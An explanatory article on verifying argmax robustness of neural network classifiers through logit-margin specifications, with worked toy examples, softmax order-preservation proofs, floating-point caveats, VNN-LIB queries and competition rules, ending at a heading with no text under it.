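# Logit-margin specifications: how argmax robustness is verified without softmax, and what the certificate leaves out

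## Classifiers, softmax and the robustness question

A logit-margin specification is a formal statement that a classifier's answer cannot change when its input changes slightly. Classifiers sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into dogs and zebras, or programs into malware and harmless code. Most compute one raw score per class (the logit), turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and pick the class with the highest probability. A logit-margin specification compares the logits without using the probabilities.

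Such specifications belong to neural network verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how a network behaves. The most studied property in this field is robustness, which means that small changes to an input should not change the output. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) illustrates why robustness matters. Slight vandalism can make an autonomous car miss a stop sign, and a minor change to a piece of malware should not let it evade a detector.

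### One input through a small classifier

A network with two inputs and three classes is small enough to work through by hand. Its middle layer has three neurons. Each takes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. This operation is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is written ReLU(u) = max(0, u). The neurons' outputs are called the hidden features.

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
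- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The last layer is linear, with no ReLU after it, and produces one logit per class.

- z₁ = 2h₁ − h₂
- z₂ = h₂ + h₃
- z₃ = −h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + 0.5

For the input x = (1, 0.5), the weighted sums are 1.5, 1 and −0.5, so the hidden features are (1.5, 1, 0) and the neuron h₃ is inactive. The logits are (2, 1, 0). A logit can be any real number, and logits don't have to add up to a fixed total.

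Softmax turns them into something that looks like a probability distribution:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, and dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Softmax outputs are always positive and add up to one, since each is a positive share of the same total. The argmax of a vector is the index of its largest entry, which is 1 for these probabilities, so the network predicts class 1. The logits have the same argmax because softmax never reorders the scores. Albarghouthi assumes there are no ties, while Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, assigns a tied input to the tied class with the smallest index, so that every input has exactly one class.

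The confidence of a prediction is the softmax probability of the predicted class, here 0.665. It can be changed without changing the label by dividing all logits by a positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. This flattens the distribution when T is above 1 and sharpens it when T is below 1. With logits (2, 1, 0), the confidence in class 1 drops to 0.506 at T = 2 and rises to 0.867 at T = 0.5, and the prediction is class 1 in both cases. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee that confidence is calibrated, meaning that predictions made at 0.665 are right about two times in three.

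### The ball around an input

A specification must define which small changes to an input are permitted. It usually permits all inputs within some distance ε of a given input x, a set called a perturbation ball. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, write this ball as the set of points z with ‖z − x‖_p ≤ ε, where p determines how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ norm measures distance by the largest change in any coordinate, so every coordinate may shift by up to ε independently of the others. The ball is then a square for the toy network and a 784-dimensional box for a 28-by-28-pixel image.

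An adversarial example is a point in the ball that the network assigns to a different class than the centre x. Argmax robustness means that no such point exists, so argmax z(x′) = argmax z(x) for every x′ in the ball. Most of the difficulty comes from having to establish this for every point. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the same universal quantifier in its definition, as does practically any formal account of the property.

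The toy network behaves like this at the centre and at two nearby points:

| Input | Hidden features | Logits | Softmax | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (1.5, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.6) | (1.2, 1.1, 0) | (1.3, 1.1, 0.4) | (0.449, 0.368, 0.183) | 1 |
| (0.85, 0.65) | (1.05, 1.15, 0) | (0.95, 1.15, 0.6) | (0.342, 0.417, 0.241) | 2 |

The classifier still predicts class 1 at (0.9, 0.6), a corner of the ball of radius 0.1, but (0.85, 0.65), a corner of the ball of radius 0.15, is an adversarial example. A claim of robustness therefore needs to specify the radius.

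The definition also doesn't refer to the true class, so a network can be argmax-robust around an image it misclassifies, and the proof then certifies the wrong prediction. Some work on training, including *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), compares against the correct label instead. A proof of that version also rules out errors inside the ball.

### Why tests do not add up to a proof

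One adversarial example is enough to refute robustness, but no number of passed tests can prove it. In the toy network at radius 0.13, the adversarial examples all lie in a sliver near one corner that fills about a thousandth of the square. A tester who draws a thousand points at random from the square has roughly a 37 percent chance of missing them all.

A box around a 784-pixel image has 2^784 corners, or about 10^236, not counting its interior. Albarghouthi points out that a computer can represent only finitely many images, because it stores numbers in finitely many bits, but there are still far too many to test. Searches that follow the network's gradients towards likely misclassifications find adversarial examples much faster than random sampling does, but they cannot check every image either. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading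 Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, observe that testing and adversarial attacks handle one input at a time and so can never exhaust the space.

A proof has to cover points that nobody has run, which is possible for the toy network at radius 0.1. Throughout that square, the weighted sum behind h₁ stays between 1.2 and 1.8, the one behind h₂ between 0.7 and 1.3, and the one behind h₃ between −0.7 and −0.3. No neuron switches on or off, so every logit is a linear function of the input (z₁, for instance, is 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1). Every point in the square is a weighted average of the four corners, so each logit's value there is the same weighted average of its values at the corners. Since z₁ is the largest logit at all four corners, with its narrowest lead of 0.2 at (0.9, 0.6), it is the largest everywhere in the square.

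### What a verifier promises

A verifier searches for arguments of this kind automatically. Given a network and a specification, it tries to return either a certificate, which is a proof that the property holds on the whole region, or a counterexample. For argmax robustness, a counterexample is an adversarial example.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it decides every query given enough time. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter notion of soundness, under which the tool must also never report a violation that does not exist. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because even a useless tool that returns "unknown" for every query is sound.

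Many practical verifiers are sound and incomplete. They compute a set that contains every output the network can produce from an input region and is easier to describe than the exact set of those outputs. If everything in this larger set satisfies the specification, so does the network on that region. If some output in the set violates the specification, it may be a false alarm, because the network may never produce that output.

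Branch and bound, the approach behind the leading complete tools, deals with false alarms by splitting the problem. Zhang and colleagues give a small example in which a network's output O must satisfy O + 2.5 ≥ 0 for all inputs in a unit square. The approximate verifier first returns a bound of −2.1, which is too low to certify the property, and its proposed counterexample is spurious. The procedure then picks a ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is positive and one where it is negative, each requiring less approximation. Both cases still raise false alarms, so it splits each again. Of the four resulting subproblems, two have a bound of 0.4 and are safe, one raises another false alarm at −0.3, and the one at −1.4 contains a real counterexample, which ends the search.

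The annual competition for these tools penalizes unsoundness. The rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) give 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for a timeout or "unknown", and −150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one claiming a violation has to prove it, since anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

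Many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real arithmetic, but the network runs in floating point. Ladner and colleagues concede that the validity of a counterexample extremely close to the boundary can therefore depend on the numerical details of execution. Their 2026 rules require the input to meet the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output meets it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ avoids the penalty, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof.

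### Straight pieces, and a curve that has none

Completeness is possible for ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. Each neuron is either on and passes its weighted sum through unchanged, or off and outputs zero. When the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a single linear function on the part of the input space where those states occur. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (Fang and Serra, 2026) illustrates this with a network of two inputs and five hidden neurons. One neuron computes max(0, x₂ − 0.7), so it has no influence below the line x₂ = 0.7. Each neuron has such a line, and the five lines divide the unit square into 12 regions. Five lines can divide a plane into at most 16 regions, so not all 32 on/off combinations of the five neurons can occur.

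Exact solvers use this directly. Fang and Serra give each neuron a variable that must be 0 or 1, with linear constraints that make the neuron's output equal its weighted sum when the variable is 1 and zero when it is 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem for which mature software exists. Wurm describes the same structure in terms of logic, as a procedure that guesses which neurons are on and which constraint fails, then solves a linear program to check whether any input fits the guess. The procedure always ends because there are finitely many guesses, but it may take very long, since N neurons can have up to 2^N combinations. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

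The exponential function curves everywhere, so no finite list of linear cases can represent it, and a solver for linear constraints can only approximate it. It is not even known whether an algorithm can answer every verification query involving exponentials, however long it runs. Isac and colleagues studied networks whose neurons may use sigmoid or tanh, two smooth activation functions built from exponentials. They proved that deciding every verification query about such networks is equivalent to a problem the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s, the problem of whether an algorithm can settle every statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and exp. Such an algorithm exists for statements without exp, but with exp its existence has been proved only by assuming Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved claim in number theory. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) still needed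 that assumption when they re-derived the result in March in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*. In September, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still described decidability as a conjecture.

Tools can still handle smooth functions approximately, but without a guarantee of eventually reaching an answer. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, encloses sigmoid and tanh between linear bounds and refines the bounds by splitting.

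Softmax contains one exponential per class, so adding it to a ReLU network seems to make the problem harder for an exact solver. How much harder is less clear, because the theorem of Isac and colleagues concerns sigmoid and tanh neurons inside the network and does not automatically carry over to a single softmax at the end. Fang and Serra confirm that a linear optimisation model cannot contain softmax directly. Whether the model needs softmax depends on the property being verified. The predicted class depends only on the order of the logits, so a proof that it cannot change does not need softmax. A proof about confidence has to take softmax into account, because softmax produces the confidence values. In the toy network's ball of radius 0.1, the confidence drops from 0.665 to 0.449 even though the label never changes.

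## Why softmax can be dropped when only the predicted class matters

Softmax divides the exponential of every logit by the same total. Write S = Σ_k exp(z_k) for that total and take two classes i and j at one input. Subtracting their probabilities gives

p_i − p_j = (exp(z_i) − exp(z_j)) / S

S is a sum of positive numbers, so p_i − p_j has the same sign as its numerator, e^{z_i} − e^{z_j}. The exponential function is strictly increasing, so p_i > p_j exactly when z_i > z_j, and the probabilities tie exactly when the logits do. This holds for every pair of classes, so softmax preserves the whole ranking, including the top place.

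Dividing the probabilities makes S disappear altogether:

p_i / p_j = exp(z_i − z_j)

If one class's logit is 1 higher than another's, softmax makes that class e ≈ 2.718 times as probable as the other, whatever the remaining logits are. At (1, 0.5), the toy network gives classes 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.665 and 0.245, which have this ratio up to rounding.

### From one input to the whole ball

At every input in the ball, the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, provided that ties are broken by the same rule. The network therefore has the same adversarial examples with or without softmax, so removing softmax doesn't change whether it is robust. Because this step involves no approximation, a complete verifier stays complete, and any counterexample it finds in the logits also changes the label of the full classifier. For a ReLU network, exact solvers can handle the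 remaining problem.

Fang and Serra state this step in an appendix on softmax in linear optimisation models. They take an input that the network correctly assigns to class i and look for a small perturbation that moves it to a particular class j. The natural objective to maximise is p_j − p_i, which is positive when class j has a higher probability than class i. A linear model cannot express that objective, so they maximise z_j − z_i instead. They argue that solving this problem to optimality still yields an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists.

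Softmax can be dropped when checking whether the predicted class can change, because the maximum logit difference over the ball has the same sign as the maximum probability difference. Only the sign is guaranteed to match. Suppose class 2 is the target and the ball contains one input with logits (0, 2, 1.9) and another with logits (0, 1.5, −10). Class 2's logit lead over class 1 is larger at the first input (2 against 1.5), but its probability lead is larger at the second (0.635 against 0.424), because class 3 takes almost no probability there. Maximising the two differences can therefore return different adversarial examples, which is harmless when any adversarial example will do but would matter to someone who wanted the most confident mistake in the ball.

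Most verification research leaves out softmax. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu et al., 2023) noted that the field had concentrated on the outputs before softmax and had hardly explored formal reasoning about the probabilities it produces.

### Other maps that keep the order

The proof requires only that the exponential is increasing and that softmax treats every class the same way. Adding the same constant to every logit also preserves their order, even if the constant varies from input to input. So does dividing them all by a positive temperature or applying the same strictly increasing function to each.

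Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues (2020), in *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks*, call a map f intra order-preserving if, for every logit vector z and every pair of classes i and j, f_i(z) > f_j(z) exactly when z_i > z_j, and f_i(z) = f_j(z) exactly when z_i = z_j. They studied recalibration, which adjusts a network's confidence after training, and point out that a recalibration map is guaranteed to preserve the top-k predictions if and only if it is intra order-preserving.

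They also characterise every continuous map of this kind, and the recipe is easy to follow:

1. Sort the logits from largest to smallest.
2. Replace each gap between neighbours with a new one, positive where the old gap was positive and zero where it was zero.
3. Choose the lowest value freely, add the gaps up from there, and return the results to their original classes.

The new gaps may depend on the entire logit vector, as long as they vary continuously with it. For example, the map may turn (2, 1, 0) into (5.1, 5, 0), which temperature scaling cannot do. Rahimi and colleagues prove that if each output may depend only on its own logit, the map must apply the same continuous increasing function to every class.

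Applying a different increasing function to each logit can change the predicted class. For example, multiplying only the first of the logits (2, 1, 0) by 0.4 gives (0.8, 1, 0), which changes the prediction from class 1 to class 2. A certificate for the predicted class remains valid after any recalibration that is intra order-preserving, meaning that it keeps each input's logits in the same order, as a change of temperature does. After a recalibration that rescales classes separately, the verifier has to run again.

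### Order within one input, not between two

Raising a class's logit increases its softmax probability if the other logits stay fixed, but the probability can fall if another logit rises too. With logits (2, 0, 0), class 1 has probability 0.787. Raising only its logit to 3 increases the probability to 0.909, but if the second logit also rises to 3, giving (3, 3, 0), the probability falls to 0.488.

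The derivatives show both effects. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015), a paper on training ensembles, gives them in a single formula, which splits into two cases:

∂p_i/∂z_i = p_i(1 − p_i)  and  ∂p_i/∂z_j = −p_i p_j for j ≠ i

A class's softmax probability rises with its own logit and falls when any other logit rises. Perturbing an input usually changes all the logits at once, so a class's probability can fall even when its own logit rises. This happens inside the toy network's certified ball of radius 0.1. At (1.09, 0.56), the logits are (2.03, 1.21, 0.09). Class 1 has a slightly higher logit than at the centre, but its probability has dropped from 0.665 to 0.631.

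Rahimi and colleagues use a separate term, inter order-preserving, for maps under which raising some inputs and lowering none never lowers an output. Softmax lacks this property because its outputs always sum to one, so one probability can rise only if another falls.

The order-preservation proof compares two classes at the same input, where they share the same S. Two inputs generally have different totals. A verifier that has shown z₁ ≥ 2 throughout a ball has therefore established no lower bound on p₁. The form of softmax that Wei and colleagues work with makes it clear what would be sufficient:

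p_i = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_j − z_i))

The softmax probability of class i depends only on the differences obtained by subtracting each other class's logit from its own, and it rises if all of these differences increase.

With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function of z₁ − z₂, so an input with a larger logit difference also has a higher probability for class 1. Fang and Serra use this for networks with a single sigmoid output, where they turn an upper limit d on the probability into a linear constraint on the sigmoid's input g. The correct constraint is g ≤ ln d − ln(1 − d); their tutorial prints the inequality the wrong way round. With three or more classes, no single logit difference determines the confidence, so confidence thresholds need separate treatment.

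### Ensembles that average probabilities

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks. In soft voting, it averages their softmax probabilities and predicts the class with the highest average. Each network has its own total S, so the proof no longer applies to the combined result. Three networks and two classes are enough for a counterexample:

| | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | (10, 0) | (0.99995, 0.00005) |
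| Network B | (0, 3) | (0.047, 0.953) |
| Network C | (0, 3) | (0.047, 0.953) |
| Mean | (3.33, 2) | (0.365, 0.635) |

The mean logits favour class 1, but the mean probabilities favour class 2. Network A's very large logit outweighs the other two networks in the mean logits because logits have no upper limit. In soft voting, A can contribute at most one vote because a probability cannot exceed one.

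Averaging logits ranks the classes by the geometric mean of their probabilities instead. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) shows that the logarithm of a softmax output is the logit minus log S, and log S is the same for every class within a network. Averaging logits therefore gives the same ranking as averaging log-probabilities, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean. In the example, the geometric means are 0.131 for class 1 and 0.035 for class 2. Network A's probability of 0.00005 for class 2 is almost enough by itself to rule that class out.

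Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025), in *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles*, asked whether the prediction of an ensemble of five handwritten-digit classifiers can change when one network fails. In their tests, each ensemble averaged the networks' probabilities, which is called soft voting. Their verifier, Marabou, does not support softmax, so for the proofs they removed the softmax layers and summed the logits. Summing logits can give a different prediction from averaging probabilities, so the proofs concern a different ensemble from the one they tested. Any counterexample can still be checked by running the original ensemble on it. A proof that no counterexample exists does not carry over to soft voting, although the paper presents its results as guarantees for soft-voting ensembles.

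The choice of rule also affects accuracy on real data. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, Burenko and Vetrov (2026) combined networks that each process one kind of input, such as sound or video. They found it crucial to average logits, and report better accuracy than with averaged probabilities. A verifier can ignore softmax for an ensemble that predicts from averaged logits, because any softmax comes after the averaging. For soft voting, which averages probabilities, it has to bound each member's softmax, for instance with the convex bounds that Wei and colleagues derived.

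### Softmax in the middle of a network

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also use softmax in their inner layers. An attention layer scores each piece of its input (a token), turns the scores into weights with softmax, and passes on a weighted average of values computed for the tokens. Later layers use this average, so the sizes of the weights matter as well as their order.

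A verifier can drop the softmax after a transformer's final logits, but it has to keep the ones inside its attention layers, because their effect depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If two tokens have values 0 and 10, scores of (1, 0) give them weights of about 0.731 and 0.269 and a weighted average of 2.69. Scores of (3, 0) rank the tokens the same way but give an average of 0.47, and a later layer can turn that difference into a different predicted class.

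In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) certify a margin between output classes without the final softmax, but they still bound each attention softmax inside the network. For each attention softmax, a verifier typically knows only an interval for each score and needs the lowest possible weighted average. They proved that the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its interval. That leaves 2^K combinations for K tokens, but sorting the tokens by value reduces them to K + 1 candidates. In each candidate, some number of the lowest-valued tokens take their highest scores and the rest take their lowest. In the example above, if the first score lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 0.5, the average has a minimum of 0.47 at scores (3, 0) and a maximum of 3.78 at (1, 0.5).

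How a verifier handles these inner softmaxes can determine whether it certifies a given input. On small attention networks that distinguish a handwritten 0 from a 1, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi certified 77.8 percent of the correctly classified images they tried at radius 0.03. CROWN, a standard method that encloses softmax between linear bounds, certified 20.3 percent.

### Decisions that use more than the order

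A system may also use its final probabilities for something other than picking the largest. Language models, for example, often sample the next token from the softmax probabilities. If the toy network chose its class that way, it would return class 1 about 67 percent of the time at the centre of its ball and 45 percent at the corner (0.9, 0.6), even though its argmax is certified to be the same at both. Similarly, a rule that acts only above a certain confidence could act at one point in a certified ball and not at another.

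The shortcut also fails when the objective adds other terms to a probability. Fang and Serra note that a solver can maximise a sigmoid output by maximising the value that enters it. This no longer works if the objective also includes a cost that depends on the input, because the best trade-off depends on how much the probability changes.

### What rounding does to the order

The proof assumes real numbers, but float32, the common 32-bit floating-point format, keeps only about seven significant digits, so rounding can make two different values equal.

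With logits (0, 10⁻⁹), class 2 has a tiny lead. The standard way to compute softmax subtracts the largest logit before exponentiating, so the program computes exp(−10⁻⁹) and exp(0). The first is about 0.999999999, which rounds to 1 in float32 because the nearest float32 number below 1 is about 0.99999994. Both classes therefore get probability 0.5. A program that breaks ties in favour of the smallest index then predicts class 1 from the probabilities and class 2 from the logits.

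Rounding in softmax can create ties, but it cannot reverse the order of two classes as long as the exponential routine never returns a smaller value for a larger input. This is because the program divides every exponential by the same number. Ties are rare because they require logits close to zero, where float32 numbers lie very close together. Near 10, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 10⁻⁶ apart, which is far enough for softmax to give them different probabilities.

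In floating-point arithmetic, other increasing functions can even reverse the order of two logits. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), which is increasing over the real numbers. In float32, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. Applying SoftSign to each logit would therefore swap the ranking of two classes with these scores. Manino and colleagues also tested whether automated tools can verify neural network code directly, using 912 benchmark problems that include the monotonicity of softmax. On average, the eight tools gave correct verdicts on 11 percent of the problems and wrong ones on 3 percent, so checking the code itself is not yet a practical solution.

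Computing softmax can also cause overflow or underflow. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) explains that exp overflows in float32 once its argument exceeds about 88, so all the major libraries subtract the largest logit first. This shift doesn't change the result in exact arithmetic. It prevents overflow but not underflow, in which a positive number too small for the format becomes zero. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) puts the underflow threshold for exp's argument at about −103.28 in float32 and −92.19 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) also finds the float32 threshold, which equals −149 ln 2 because the smallest positive float32 number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹.

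With logits (0, −110, −120), the computed probabilities are therefore exactly (1, 0, 0). The predicted class is unchanged, but the other two classes are now tied, which matters to anyone who reads the top two classes off the probabilities. Blanchard and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, consider underflow harmless when the lost terms are insignificant next to the rest of the sum. That standard is sensible for the accuracy of the probabilities, but meeting it does not guarantee that the ranking is preserved.

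Underflow can also mislead gradient-based searches for adversarial examples. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) describes how the gradients of the usual training loss with respect to the logits become zero when every wrong class underflows. A search that follows this loss then has no direction to move in, even if an adversarial example is nearby, so its failure to find one would not be evidence of robustness.

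Near-ties also cause problems for solvers that work on logits. Marabou accepts "at most" constraints but not "strictly less than", so Kovács and colleagues required a lead of at least 0.001 in the summed logits before one class counted as beating another. A proof under this encoding does not rule out smaller leads. They also report a few runs in which the solver returned a disagreement between two ensembles that made identical predictions, which they attribute to differences below the same threshold.

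### What a proof over real numbers covers

A proof over real numbers shows that one class has the largest exact logit, and therefore the largest exact probability, at every point of the ball. Extending this result to the running program also requires showing that rounding inside the network does not change which logit is largest. If rounding moves each logit by at most η anywhere in the ball, and the class's exact logit exceeds every other by more than 2η throughout the ball, then its computed logit is also the largest. Taking the argmax directly from the computed logits avoids any ties that computing softmax might introduce.

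Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much floating-point execution matters for a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic but assumes that the network does too. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found inputs with false certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images refuted none of the test images' certificates.

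Murray then deliberately changed the digit classifier's weights to add one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in float32 it magnifies the rounding errors about a million times. The altered network still classified 98.33 percent of test images correctly, against 98.40 percent before, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates. After the same change to a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9 percent of those issued. Rounding seems to be a minor concern at practical radii for networks trained in the normal way, but a real-number certificate deserves less trust when the weights come from someone with a reason to cheat.

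A bound on the rounding error η has to hold for every order of operations that the deployed system might use, so knowing the number format is not always enough. Floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may use a different order from one run to the next. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their predictions in a chosen environment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

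## Writing argmax robustness as a set of logit differences

Argmax robustness can be stated as a condition on the logits alone, without softmax. The reference class y is usually the one the network predicts at the centre of the ball, and the other K − 1 classes are its rivals. The network predicts y at an input x′ if z_y(x′) − z_j(x′) > 0 for every rival j.

Robustness requires this for every input in the ball and every rival. The order of the two "for every" conditions doesn't matter, so a verifier can take one rival at a time and look for the input where that rival comes closest. This gives the specification:

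min over x′ in the ball of (z_y(x′) − z_j(x′)) > 0, for every j ≠ y

The minimum exists because the ball is closed and bounded and the logits vary continuously with the input.

In the toy network's ball of radius 0.1, z₁ − z₂ equals 2x₁ − 6x₂ + 2 and z₁ − z₃ equals 4x₁ − 7x₂ + 1.5. Their minima are 0.2 and 0.9, so the specification holds for class 1. Both minima are at the corner (0.9, 0.6). In a larger network, the margins over different rival classes may reach their minima at different inputs.

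### The specification matrix

Each difference is a weighted sum of the logits, with weight +1 on y, −1 on the rival and 0 on everything else. Stacking these weights gives a matrix C with K − 1 rows and K columns, and the specification becomes the requirement that every entry of Cz is positive throughout the ball. For four classes and y = 1, C has these rows:

| Rival | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | z₄ | Entry of Cz |
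|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | z₁ − z₂ |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | z₁ − z₃ |
| 4 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | z₁ − z₄ |

For y = 3, the +1s move to the third column and the rivals are 1, 2 and 4. The signs flip for networks that choose the lowest output, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advisories to prevent aircraft collisions.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reduces the specification to one number, the smallest entry of Cz over all rival classes and all inputs in the ball. The network is robust if this worst-case margin is positive.

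### True label or predicted label

Zhang and colleagues use the network's own prediction at the centre as the reference class, while Melis and colleagues use the correct label from the dataset. These are the same class when the network classifies the input correctly. When it misclassifies the input, the specification based on the correct label already fails at the centre, so running the network once answers the query.

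Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that pass the true-label version, and it cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. One of the small vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition classifies 59.78 percent of its test images correctly, so no verifier could certify more than that. With predicted labels, the share can reach 100 percent, because a misclassified input also passes if its predicted label is stable.

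Predicted labels are the natural choice for checking whether a deployed system's decisions are stable, because new inputs are unlabeled. True labels are better for measuring how often a classifier is reliably right, provided the correct label is the same throughout the ball.

### The negated form and VNN-LIB

Solvers usually receive the specification in negated form, as a search for a counterexample. The opposite of "every difference is positive at every input" is "some difference is zero or negative at some input", so the solver looks for an x′ in the ball where

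z_j(x′) ≥ z_y(x′) for at least one j ≠ y

"At least one" makes this a disjunction, a list of conditions joined by "or". The answer "unsatisfiable" means no such input exists, which certifies the network, while "satisfiable" comes with an example of such an input.

VNN-LIB is the standard text format for such queries. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the current version last December. After a line with the version number, the toy network's query at radius 0.1 looks like this:

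```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,3]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.9))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.1))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.4))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 0.6))

(assert (or (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0])
            (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,0])))
```

The first block declares two inputs and three outputs. The network is in a separate file, normally in ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained models. Indices start at zero, so output 0 is z₁. All the assertions must hold at once. The first four describe the square, and the last requires the logit of class 2 or class 3 to reach that of class 1. The correct answer here is "unsatisfiable".

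The word "real" in the declarations allows the solver to treat the network as a function on real numbers, as Roy, Antony and colleagues explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026). The result may then be wrong for the running program, which uses rounded arithmetic. Declaring the type as float32 does not allow the solver to do this. Version 1.0 did not offer a choice between the two. It also lacked a formal grammar, and solvers ended up accepting incompatible variants of the format.

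*Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for the specification language Vehicle, states the property positively, requiring the label's score to exceed every other label's score. The Vehicle compiler then generates the solver queries, so users don't have to write the negated form by hand. The specification also keeps every perturbed pixel between 0 and 1, which excludes images that could not exist.

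### The yearly competition

VNN-COMP has run since 2020 and uses ONNX and VNN-LIB files. Its rules require robustness queries to take the disjunctive form above. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. The 2026 edition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks, not all of them classifiers. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools. Related problems are grouped into benchmarks, and the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, so large benchmarks don't outweigh small ones. A team at Stony Brook University built the second-place tool, vibecheck, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

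### When two logits tie

At radius 0.125, the toy network's logits at the corner (0.875, 0.625) are (1.125, 1.125, 0.5), so classes 1 and 2 tie. The strict specification fails because the difference between their logits is zero, and a verifier given the VNN-LIB query would return this corner as a counterexample. But under Wurm's rule that ties go to the smallest index, the network still predicts class 1 there, as it does everywhere else in the ball.

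To match this rule exactly, a specification must require y to beat every rival with a smaller index but allow ties with rivals that have a larger one. Requiring a strict win over every rival is simpler, and the resulting certificate is valid under any tie-breaking rule. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) counts a tie as safe, so a certificate for its specification could cover an input where the deployed program returns the tied rival.

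Strict specifications also suit solvers such as Marabou, which accept "at most" but not "strictly less than", because the solver is given the negation of the specification, and the negation of "greater than" is "at most". Agate, one of the 2026 competition tools, could not parse strict inequalities in a VNN-LIB file.

For the toy network, the tie convention changes the answer only at a radius of exactly 0.125. Numerical tolerance affects a slightly wider range of radii. For example, at radius 0.12499 the worst-case margin is 0.00008, so the network is robust, but a tool that returned the corner as a counterexample would still get full points in the competition, because the output misses the required condition by less than the permitted 0.0001.

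### A single rival

Sometimes only one mistake matters, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Dvijotham and colleagues express robustness to a targeted attack with a single vector that has +1 at the target class and −1 at the true class. The dot product of this vector with the logits must not be positive. The vector is one row of C with its signs reversed, so the condition matches that row's condition apart from the tie convention.

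At radius 0.15, the toy network passes the targeted test for class 3 because z₁ exceeds z₃ by at least 0.35 throughout the ball. It fails the test for class 2 because z₂ exceeds z₁ at one corner. Passing the test for every rival class is equivalent to ordinary argmax robustness.

A network can fail a targeted test without ever predicting the target class. At radius 0.2, the corner (0.8, 0.7) has logits (0.6, 1.2, 0.8). Class 3 has a higher logit than class 1 there, but the network predicts class 2. Throughout this ball, z₂ exceeds z₃ by at least 0.4, so the network never predicts class 3. A query that checks whether the network can predict class 3 has to require z₃ ≥ z₁ and z₃ ≥ z₂ at the same input. Ordinary robustness doesn't need a joint condition, because the prediction changes from y as soon as any other logit exceeds y's.

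### One query or many

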